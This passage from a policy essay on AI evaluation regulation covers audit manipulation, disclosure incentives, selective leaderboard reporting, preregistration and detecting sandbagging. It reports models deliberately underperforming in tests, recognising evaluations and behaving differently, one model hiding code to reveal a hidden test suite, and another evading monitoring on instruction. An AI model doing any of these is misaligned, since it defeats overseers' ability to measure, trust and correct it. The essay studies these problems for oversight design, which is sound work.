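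Despite the theorem, random samples can still measure the original model accurately, but they can't limit what a replacement does. If the auditor could verify that the bank was still using the same weights, the bank would lose the freedom to replace the model, which the theorem assumes it has. The paper concludes that regulators need more than black-box access.

The proof covers models that give yes-or-no answers and measures such as the difference in approval rates between two groups. Language models are more flexible than most classifiers, so the reasoning probably carries over to testing them for dangerous abilities, but the paper doesn't prove this.

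*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that gives false answers during an audit. It shows that a company that knows what the auditor will compare its answers with can always find answers that look both fair and honest. The paper therefore proposes that the auditor secretly collect examples with known correct answers, and become suspicious if the company makes more mistakes on them than a good model would.

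In experiments with employment data and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Checking more examples, up to 5,000, removed nearly all the room for deception in one of the four cases, recognising smiles, a task on which honest models make few mistakes. In the other three, the company could still hide part of the difference.

The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues describes a check that hides from the company which questions count. The company first answers a large, agreed set of questions and commits to its answers. The auditor then reads a random sample of them through *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method of looking up entries in a database without revealing which ones. The auditor also includes some questions whose true answers it already knows, for instance from using the public product. If any of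 the company's answers to those questions differs from the true one, the auditor has caught the company changing its answers.

For a dataset used to predict reoffending, the researchers calculated that a company hiding half of a racial disparity would have to falsify 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 with their method. With 50 known answers, the chance of catching the company rose from 68% to 90%. For a hate-speech dataset in which one group was very small, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. The cryptography takes little time, between a millisecond and four seconds in their measurements, depending on the size of the database.

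The company still knows every question, so it could answer them all with a safer model than the one it sells. The auditor could then rely only on the answers it already knew. The researchers call their method a proof of concept, and it applies more directly to fairness than to dangerous abilities.

### Private questions from a published specification

A regulator can combine the advantages of published and secret tests by publishing a specification and drawing new private questions from it for each test.

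| Kind of test | Can another tester reproduce the result? | Can a developer train for the exact questions? | Does the developer know the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and published | Yes, with the same questions | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed and secret | Only with access to the questions | Yes, once it has seen them | No |
| New private questions from a published specification | Roughly, with a new sample | No, unless questions leak or recur | Yes |

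It could work as follows:

1. The regulator publishes the risks, the kinds of task, the level of access, the token budget, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the pass mark.
2. Specialists write a large pool of tasks that fit the specification. The regulator publishes a hash of the pool, so that it can later prove it didn't add questions to catch a particular company.
3. The developer submits a hash of the model it wants to release.
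4. Only then does the regulator draw a random sample from the pool and run the test.
5. A second tester draws another sample and repeats part of the test.
6. The regulator retires the questions it has used and publishes those that are safe to publish, so that outsiders can check the scoring.

Two honest testers will not get identical results. If a model can complete 30% of the tasks in the pool, two samples of 200 tasks will usually give scores within 9 percentage points of each other, and two samples of 1,000 will usually give scores within 4 points. The regulator has to allow for this when it sets the pass mark. It can also test an old, unchanged model on each new sample to see whether the questions have become harder or easier.

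Retiring questions is expensive because specialists have to keep writing new ones, but reusing them gradually reveals the test to the developer. Suppose each test draws 200 questions at random from a pool of 2,000. A developer whose servers run the test can record the questions, and after seven tests it will have seen about 52% of the pool. If its model gives dangerous answers to 10% of new questions but has been trained to refuse the recorded ones, the next test will show a rate of only about 4.8%, and a regulator with a 5% limit would approve the model. Frequent retesting after updates makes this problem worse, unless testers run the model on their own servers or never reuse a question.

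Testers also have to keep the answers from the model. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden test suite. Testers therefore need to check a test environment's security before relying on it, and they should keep the scoring program on a machine the model can't reach.

New questions don't hide the fact that a test is taking place. Volkswagen's software only had to detect that a test was under way, and some models can do this too. The regulator can do the equivalent of driving the car on ordinary roads by sending some of the questions through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the answers with those from the official test. If the public service gives harmful answers that the tested version refused to give, the regulator has evidence that the test didn't represent real use. If a developer uses a model only in-house,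 the regulator can't do this and would need access to logs of how the developer's staff and software use the model, and some way to check that the logs are complete.

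## Which test results should be disclosed, and does a duty to disclose discourage testing?

Developers run many tests that no regulator asked for, and outsiders learn the results only if the developer shares them. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument in 1981 that suggests developers might disclose nearly everything even if they don't have to.

### Why silence can give a developer away

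Suppose tests show that a third of models have a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, a third have an 8% chance and a third have a 12% chance. Each developer knows its own result and can prove it. Customers and the regulator know only the average, 7%. Each percentage point of risk they attribute to a model costs its developer $1 million in lost business.

If every developer stays silent, outsiders assume a 7% risk for every model. A developer with a 1% model can save $6 million by disclosing its result, so it does. Outsiders then know that every silent developer has an 8% or a 12% model, so they assume 10%. Developers with 8% models can now save $2 million by disclosing, so they disclose too. Only developers with 12% models stay silent, and outsiders can infer their risk. Economists call this *unravelling*.

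This argument works if the informed party, here the developer, can prove any true claim, a condition given in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019). Outsiders must also know that the developer has a result, disclosure must cost the developer little, and somebody must notice when a developer discloses nothing. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits Ronald Dye with showing in 1985 what happens when outsiders can't tell a developer with something to hide from one that never tested. If half of the developers in the example haven't tested, outsiders estimate an 8.25% risk for a model with no disclosed result, so a developer whose model has a 12% risk saves $3.75 million by staying silent. If 80% haven't tested, that estimate falls to 7.4%, and developers whose models have an 8% risk stay silent too.

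Disclosure costs can also stop the unravelling, but only if they are large enough to offset the benefits, as *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out. If everyone has tested and disclosure costs $1 million, developers with 8% models still disclose. At $5 million they don't, because disclosure saves them at most $4 million. For an AI developer, the main loss from disclosure may be a trade secret that the result reveals. Old results may also go undisclosed. In the model in *Information Divergence*, parties with fresh observations pay to certify them and those with stale ones stay silent. A developer that last tested its model several updates ago may likewise prefer not to disclose the test date.

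Some audiences have never considered the danger. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) finds that a seller is less likely to disclose a product's bad effects when more of its customers are unaware that such effects exist. In the example, if more than a third of customers assume that AI models carry no risk, a developer with an 8% model does better by not raising the subject. A regulator is more likely than the public to notice a missing result, so unravelling should work better when developers report to a regulator.

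### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Requiring developers to disclose whatever they know about their models' risks can discourage testing, because a developer that hasn't tested has nothing to disclose. The duty also makes silence less suspicious. If the law is effective, outsiders can conclude that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they have no reason to assume it is hiding bad results.

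Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that when testing is free, a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Without a duty to disclose, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result, so sellers test and disclose. With a duty, a silent developer in the example gets the average estimate of 7%. If it tests, it is equally likely to have to disclose 1%, 8% or 12%, which also average 7%. It therefore gains nothing on average by testing, and a developer that dislikes risk would rather not test.

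Testing frontier models is expensive, so Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, are a closer guide. They make these assumptions:

- Firms don't know their products' risks at first, and each firm has its own private cost of finding out.
- A firm that tests learns the exact risk and can prove it.
- Customers can't see whether a firm has tested.
- The state can find out what a firm knows, at least some of the time, because it can compel testimony.

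Suppose half of the developers in the example can test for $2 million and the other half would have to spend $10 million.

| | Voluntary disclosure | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that outsiders assume for a silent model | 8.25% | 7% |
| Average loss of business without testing | $8.25 million | $7 million |
| Average loss of business after testing | $5.75 million | $7 million |
| Most that a developer would pay for a test | $2.5 million | Nothing |
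| Share of models whose risk outsiders learn | One third | None |

In the example, developers with cheap tests use them and publish the good results if disclosure is voluntary, but nobody tests under a duty to disclose. This exaggerates how much the duty discourages testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms under the duty still gain something from testing, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price, but fewer firms test than under voluntary disclosure. If demand falls linearly with price, a firm under the duty gains exactly half of what society gains from the information, so too few firms test.

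Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure has the advantage that more good news reaches customers, who then buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. This is a weak argument for leaving disclosure of catastrophic risks to developers, because a regulator mainly needs the bad news, which voluntary disclosure never reveals. But secret testing has one benefit that the paper leaves out, because a developer that privately discovers a danger may fix it.

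### Adding a duty to test

The problem goes away if developers can't choose not to test. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, a duty to disclose would do no harm. Suppose the regulator treats every untested model as a 12% risk. Testing then saves a developer $5 million on average, even though it must disclose the result, so the developers with $2 million tests run them. The others lose $12 million without testing and $17 million with it, so they still don't test. If the regulator refuses untested models, these developers will also test as long as release is worth more than $17 million to them.

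A duty to test covers only the tests the regulator thought to require. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how well a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes but not whether its smoke is poisonous. Similarly, a developer that must run a listed biology test still has little reason to look for unlisted dangers if it would have to disclose what it found.

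Tougher enforcement has the same drawback. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) finds that it reduces selective reporting but also leads firms to search for less information. Tougher enforcement can even make sellers less likely to disclose what they already know. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies a seller that must pay the buyer damages if it is caught withholding information. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught rise. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. If so, fines paid to the state would not have this effect.

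Strict liability makes disclosure less important in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Customers who know they will receive full compensation don't need to know the risk, and the firm has its own reason to learn it. Strict liability doesn't help if the damage would exceed the developer's assets.

### One pass out of five

A developer can mislead a regulator without saying anything false. Suppose a developer in the running example runs five independent tests and shows the regulator only one that its model passed. A dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing each test, so its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. A safe model almost always passes at least one. By Bayes' rule, the disclosed pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 17%. A regulator that believed this was the only test would put the chance at 7.7% and, with a 10% limit, approve the model.

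| Tests run, with one pass shown | Dangerous models that can show a pass | Safe models that can show a pass | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 51% | 99% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 83% | Over 99.9% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 97% | Over 99.9% | 19.5% |

The complete record would be much more informative. If the regulator saw all five results, the chance of danger would be 0.1% after five passes, 31% after three, and 99.5% after one. A regulator that knew only how many tests the developer had run could work out most of this. A developer with more passes would show them, so if it shows one pass from five tests, the regulator can infer that the other four failed. The unravelling argument therefore holds again once the number of tests is known.

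Developers can also be selective before testing, by choosing an easy test. *Test Design*, an economics paper on certification, finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. It also finds that a social planner could make the market better informed by raising the standard for a pass.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented dispute about selective reporting in AI concerns a public ranking of models by popularity, rather than tests of how dangerous they are. The ranking is published by Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

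In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the one they chose. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found ten private versions from Google and none from academic laboratories.

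To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but they report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this in the paper.

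Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. By its own analysis, a company that tested 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical response to the simulation, distinguishes choosing a better model from choosing one that scored higher by chance. It argues that helping a company find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

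This distinction is right, but the overlapping margins don't refute the criticism, because a company that can pick its best score benefits from that noise. With margins as wide as those in the experiment, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points above its true level on average. New votes on Arena would correct this, but they would not reveal the scores of the other 26 versions. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response ignored this point.

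Singh, Nan and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions each company can test at a time, for example to three. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, partly meets these requests. Arena still allows several private versions and shares their results only with the company. But if a company tests a model privately and later releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also doesn't let anyone stop the test of a public model once the test has begun.

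A regulator could borrow the idea of fresh votes. It wants developers to choose their safest version, but it doesn't want to approve one that was merely lucky in testing. If it tests the chosen version again and ignores the result the developer used to choose it, luck in the earlier tests no longer matters.

When a new test isn't possible, the regulator can still estimate how much hidden selection would undermine a result. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate this for claims that one model beats another. Versions of the same model make similar mistakes, so testing 27 of them is equivalent to 5 to 19 independent tries in their scenarios. On another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, ordinary chance was a bigger problem than hidden selection. Of 394 claims that a model was better than the one just below it, only three had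 statistical support before allowing for hidden versions, and one of these would lose it if the company had tested three versions.

### Registering tests in advance

To find out how many tests a developer ran, a regulator can require it to register them beforehand. It could work as follows:

1. The developer files a time-stamped plan that identifies the model version, the tests, the number of runs and the scoring rule.
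2. The plan also states which results would change the decision to release.
3. The developer runs the tests and reports every result, including those of tests that it abandoned.
4. The regulator compares the reports with the register and counts a missing result as a failure.

The developer can keep the plan confidential by publishing only a hash of it before testing, and can later use the hash to show that it didn't change the plan after seeing the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, requires developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered those criteria with the public or a credible third party.

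*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that researchers can register a test before the model exists. The team tried their method on 14 models, filed their plan on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models released later. They had set the selection rules in advance, so they couldn't pick the models that gave convenient results.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes advance registration as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding appeal for a registration tool, reports that the Evaluation Cards project looked for registration details on 635 benchmarks and found none. The appeal's author has an interest in showing that the tool is needed, but the two accounts agree. Carro, Burnell and colleagues have tried to change this with *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for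 registering and reporting AI evaluations.

Even with registration, a developer could secretly run five tests and then register only the one its model passed. If the model passed by luck, it still has only a 30% chance of passing the official run. But if the test can't detect this model's danger, the model will pass again. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the tests itself, and it can check the developer's computing logs for unregistered runs.

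A registration rule that covered every experiment would also discourage exploratory testing, for the same reason that a general duty to disclose would. It would be better to require registration only for tests that a developer uses to support a release. The developer would keep logs of its other tests for auditors but would not have to publish them.

### Who should see the results

Public disclosure lets researchers, journalists and customers check a developer's claims and see whether the regulator acted on what it knew. But a report that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards also helps attackers. In *No Safety Without Standards*, Lee (2024) describes this dilemma for red teams and recommends that developers send their findings, with a log of the repairs, to a central body. Stelling and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice has developers give their safety frameworks to the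 AI Office, while California requires developers to publish theirs.

Who should be told a test result depends partly on who could act on it. Polinsky and Shavell observe that people who know about a risk can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug with food. If an AI agent sometimes deletes files, its users need to know so that they can keep copies. If a certain sequence of prompts makes a model explain how to grow a virus, the details wouldn't help ordinary users protect themselves, but the developer, the regulator, and other developers whose models may have the same weakness need them.

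Sharing test results with other developers can reduce the incentive to test, because large language models often share weaknesses. A developer that pays for a test and shares the result gives its competitors free information about their own models, so each may wait for another to go first. Polinsky and Shavell rule out this effect by assuming that every firm makes a different product and can learn nothing about it from another firm's result. The regulator could pay for tests of common weaknesses or divide the cost among developers.

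| Finding | What the public sees | What the regulator sees | What other developers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a test that supports a release | Model version, tests, number of runs and scores | The full record, including failed and abandoned tests | The public report |
| A problem that users can guard against | An immediate warning | Full details | Full details |
| A working attack on the safeguards | That it exists and how serious it is, with more after a repair | Full details through a secure channel | Enough to check and repair their own models |
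| Instructions for a weapon, produced during a test | That the model could produce them | The instructions, on a secure site | The kind of request, without the answer |
| An unexpected danger found by voluntary testing | A summary after the regulator has assessed it | A prompt report | The kind of failure |

Even a summary has to contain enough for readers to judge it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department (ISED), advises testers to share enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. A public report could leave out the wording of an attack but still give the number of attempts, the success rate and the testers' access. Details of an attack on a hosted model may become safe to publish once the developer has fixed the vulnerability. If a model's weights are public, old copies stay vulnerable, so the details may never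 be safe to publish.

When developers use test results to support a release, it makes sense to require them to run the tests, register them in advance and report every result, with penalties for omissions. The rules for unexpected dangers should be gentler, because developers can avoid finding these by not looking. Suppose a search costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a danger. Reporting the danger would delay the release and cost the developer $50 million, while leaving it unfixed would lead to an accident that cost the developer $40 million. Searching then costs $6 million on average and not searching costs $4 million, so the developer doesn't search. If the regulator allowed a limited release during repairs, and reporting then cost only $20 million, searching would cost $3 million on average. The regulator should offer these terms only to developers that report promptly,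 which it can check using the dates in their test logs.

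## What if the model itself hides what it can do?

A developer can search for dangers, report every result and still mislead the regulator if its model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests). *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure, where the model lacks the ability, and from refusal, where the model declines for safety reasons, though all three can produce the same low score.

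A model can sandbag even if its developer is honest. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and that a model trained not to refuse may learn to give poor answers instead. A model might also recognise a test and underperform to avoid the consequences of a high score.

A model can hide an ability it has but can't fake one it lacks. If it breaks into a well-defended test network, it has shown that it can do so, provided it didn't cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did in METR's tests. If it fails, it may lack the ability or be hiding it. A good result on a test of how a model tends to behave isn't proof in the same way, because a model that would misuse its access can still behave well while testers are watching.

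A failure can occasionally reveal ability. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, and fewer than one guesser in 1,000 will get no more than 10. A person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. Neuropsychologists use this principle to detect faked symptoms. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested it on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the correct answers, and this check isn't designed to catch that.

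### Permissions that depend on a test

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how to set rules for an AI agent whose abilities and aims are both unknown. An agent's type consists of its capability, which is the set of actions it can take and what it can learn about the world, and its preferences, which are the outcomes it acts to bring about. One type can imitate another only if it can pass every test the other can pass, so a more capable agent can imitate a less capable one but not the reverse.

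Applied to permissions, the framework works as follows:

1. The regulator announces which actions it will permit after each test result.
2. The agent takes the test and can score at or below its true ability.
3. The regulator grants the permissions that go with the score.
4. The agent learns the details of its task and acts.

Bergemann and colleagues extend the revelation principle to agents that act as well as report. Because the agent acts after the test, the rules have to deter it from hiding an ability during the test to get looser permissions and then using that ability.

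Developers' safety frameworks are rules of this kind. They require stronger safeguards for models that score higher on tests of dangerous abilities, so a model that scores low may be released more widely.

### When does the agent gain by underperforming?

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy computing time. The amount the agent needs each day is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and only the agent learns the figure. The company wants it to spend exactly that amount, and the company's loss is the square of the difference between what the agent spends and what it needs. An aligned agent spends what it needs, while a misaligned one tries to spend $50 more. The company can't check the daily need, so it can only set a spending limit.

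The agent is equally likely to be one of two types. The more capable type can handle orders up to $100, and the less capable type can handle orders up to $80. An aligned agent needs no limit below what it can handle. The best limit for a misaligned agent is $50, which makes it spend $50 every day. The company's results depend on which type is aligned.

| | Only the more capable type is aligned | Only the less capable type is aligned |
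|---|---|---|
| Best limit for the less capable type | $50 | $80 |
| Best limit for the more capable type | $100 | $50 |
| Average loss if the company knows the type | 417 | 430 |
| Average loss with the best single limit, about $65 | 539 | 539 |
| Average loss if the company applies each type's best limit according to the test score | 417 | 610 |

If the more capable type is aligned, it gains nothing by underperforming, because a low score would cut its limit from $100 to $50. The less capable type would benefit from the $100 limit, but it fails when tested on a $100 order. The company therefore does as well as if it had known the model's type from the start.

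If the more capable type is misaligned, it fails the $100 order on purpose and gets a limit of $80 instead of $50. The company's average loss is then 610, which is higher than with no test. To remove the incentive to fail, the company must not set lower limits for higher scores. The best limits that meet this condition are the same for both types, so the test doesn't help. A test that the agent couldn't sandbag would reduce the average loss from 539 to 430.

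Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities, with permissions that set an upper limit on the model's actions. If alignment improves as capability rises, the regulator does as well with evaluation as it would with full knowledge. If alignment gets worse, the best rule gives every model the same permissions. If moderately capable models are the worst aligned, the regulator may give a range of models the same limit and relax it only for those that prove they are more capable.

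It isn't clear which case describes current models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach its Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 is its most aligned model to date, as measured by its automated audit.

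*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes OpenAI's conclusion. It cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra took malicious actions in simulated environments up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether internet access was allowed.

OpenAI acknowledges that its alignment results are limited because models can recognise evaluations. A misaligned model that behaves well in tests would look aligned. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that more capable models are better aligned just because they do better on alignment tests.

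### Do models respond to incentives?

These results assume that a model acts as if it had stable preferences and adjusts its test performance to the permissions offered. Bergemann and colleagues treat preferences as, at a minimum, a compact way to describe consistent choices, without claiming that models have desires. They cite studies that found such consistency in language models, but acknowledge that a model's measured preferences can depend on the prompt.

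They describe two ways a model could come to sandbag. It might understand that a test affects how it is treated later. In experiments they cite, models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of knowledge. The other way is selection, which doesn't require the model to understand the test's consequences. If developers retrain every model they catch misbehaving, the models that remain may be those that misbehave only when nobody is checking.

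The assumption could be wrong in either direction. A model that never connects a test with its later permissions won't sandbag to gain looser ones, so evaluation could work even if capable models are worse aligned. But a model with a fixed habit of underperforming will do so regardless of incentives, and would still fail the test if the company in the example promised a $100 limit for a high score.

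If a low score allows a wider release, a developer has an incentive to make its model underperform, even if the model has no preferences about its permissions.

### A game with two hidden sandbaggers

Taylor and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether investigators could catch sandbagging models. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two to underperform on some tests. The other three were harmless, but the team gave two of them odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

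One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on most tasks, while the other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. The red team could restore each model's full performance with a hidden trigger, which confirmed that the ability was still there.

The blue team had done fairly well in a practice game with simpler models, catching one of two sandbaggers and raising no false alarms. In the first phase of the real game, it had 160 person-hours but could not train the models, and it classified only one of the five correctly. It flagged Oak, but it also flagged all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar, the other sandbagger, was fit for release. One of the harmless models was a copy of a weak model that the team already had as a trusted reference, padded to look larger. The team put the chance that this copy was sandbagging at 95%, partly because it expected a larger model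 to do better.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model but lowered its estimate for Oak to 49%, so it got two out of five right. Its stated probabilities were probably more extreme than its real beliefs, because the rules required high confidence to win.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar, and raised false alarms about harmless models |
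| Trying different prompts | Improved some harmless models as much as the sandbaggers |
| Looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity | Correctly pointed to Cedar, but also gave false alarms |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but also improved some harmless models |
| Training on an answer from a different test | Helped with Cedar but not with Oak |
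| Training the models not to refuse | Improved none of them |
| Adding random noise to the models' weights (tried after the game) | Gave small and unreliable improvements |

Cedar's internal activity showed strong signs of deception, and relying on them would have improved the team's predictions in the first phase. The team didn't trust them enough because it couldn't be sure what the detectors were measuring.

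### Why training did better than prompting

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that has learned to underperform can still do so when given a new prompt. The blue team tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and also showed the models worked examples. Cedar improved less than the trusted reference model. Different harmless models responded to different prompts, so the team never found a reliable way to tell a suspicious improvement from an ordinary one.

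Training changes a model's weights and can overwrite a habit of hiding what it can do. The blue team trained each model repeatedly on a single correct answer from a stronger model. One answer to a chemistry question can't teach a model much chemistry, so a large improvement on the other questions suggests that the model already had the ability.

The inference fails if the example reveals the solution. In one test, models played noughts and crosses against an opponent that always responded to the same moves in the same way. After training on one successful game, most models, including harmless ones, could repeat it and score close to 100%. A harmless model also gained 10 percentage points on a science test, so the blue team kept suspecting it.

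The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, compared with 13 points when they used the hidden trigger. Training can therefore raise a model's score by more than the model was hiding.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An investigator who wants to show that a model is sandbagging has to rule out innocent reasons for its higher score after training, while a regulator that only wants to know what the model can do can use that score whatever the reason. But training requires deep access to the model, and the testers must have correct answers to train on, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

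Newer methods examine the model's internal workings. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability* disabled the attention heads (components that relate parts of a text to one another) whose connections changed most during sandbagging. This recovered more of the hidden ability and barely reduced the model's performance when it was not sandbagging.

The game doesn't show how well any of these methods would work on a frontier model. It had one blue team, and both sandbaggers came from the same open model. The red team also trained them directly to sandbag, and that behavior may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops for its own ends. Such a model might perform well on examples that look like training and keep underperforming elsewhere. But it might also have to reason about its plan in writing, where investigators could find it.

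Anthropic found no instances of sandbagging when it monitored Claude Opus 5 inside the company. The technology site Sify reports that in OpenAI's adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes underperform without detection when researchers told it to evade monitoring. This result doesn't show whether Astra would do so without being told to.

### How often do models recognise a test?

A model that sandbags only in tests must be able to recognise them, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google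 scored higher than that company's older ones.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's own traffic. About 11% of the variation in how test-like those conversations seemed depended on which model wrote the replies, though this should have made no difference.

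Models mention evaluations much less often when nobody asks. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as an evaluation in less than 5% of their written reasoning under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found such remarks to be extremely rare, but warns that they give only a lower limit on how often models recognise a test, because a model can do so without writing it down. The rate of such remarks varies greatly with the model and the test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

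*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that questioning a model after a test can't show whether it recognised the test while it was answering.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. The same paper cites one experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about evaluations changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had little or no effect on open models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

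Sandbagging is easier to notice when a model mistakes real conversations for tests. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests but also mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, which is roughly the accuracy of the best models in *EvalDetectBench*. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, more than 99% of the conversations it takes for tests are real. A model that underperformed whenever it suspected a test would do so in a fifth of real conversations, and its developer would probably notice.

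This protection is weaker for dangerous abilities. Few ordinary users ask a model to break into a network, so testers may send a much larger share of such requests. A model could underperform on those requests alone without inconveniencing many people. More realistic tests, including private questions sent through ordinary accounts, would make this harder.

### What a failed attempt shows

When testers try and fail to bring out a dangerous ability, the regulator needs to know how often their method succeeds on models that are hiding one. It would need this success rate if, for example, it thought there was a 20% chance that a model had a certain ability and would hide it from an ordinary test.

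| How often the method brings out a hidden ability | Chance that the model has the ability after a failed attempt |
|---|---|
| Never | 20% |
| 22% of the time | 16% |
| 50% of the time | 11% |
| 90% of the time | 2.4% |
| 99% of the time | 0.2% |

A regulator with a 10% limit can rely on a failed attempt if the method works at least 56% of the time. For a regulator with a 5% limit, the method must work at least 79% of the time. Training on one correct answer worked on both sandbaggers in the auditing game, but two successes in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%. Testers would need six successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 56%, and 13 to show that it is above 79%.

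They could collect this evidence with planted flaws, as in *AuditBench*, but in copies of the model they are testing. The developer would train some copies to hide a difficult but harmless ability, in different ways, and mix them with ordinary copies. If a method can't tell which copies are hiding the ability, a regulator should give little weight to its failure to find hidden abilities in the original model. Even a method that passes this test may miss kinds of concealment that the developer didn't think to imitate.

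If testers can't show that their method works, the regulator shouldn't loosen restrictions on a model because of a low score. It can set the restrictions as if the model were as capable as the evidence allows, and loosen them when something else, such as better safeguards, reduces the risk.

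## Who should run the tests, and what do current laws require?

A tester with a reliable method may still have a reason to soften its results. If a developer chooses and pays its tester, the tester's next contract depends on a client that wants to release its model.

Suppose a tester earns $4 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If it reports that the developer's model failed, it has a 50% chance of losing the contract, an expected loss of $10 million. If it falsely reports a pass, it has a 5% chance of being caught and losing $50 million in other business, an expected loss of $2.5 million. Honest reporting is more profitable only if the chance of being caught is above 20%.

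If testers in the running example turned half of all failures into passes, 130 dangerous models and 760 safe ones would pass. A model that passed would have a 14.6% chance of being dangerous, up from 7.7%, and a regulator with a 10% limit would approve it by mistake.

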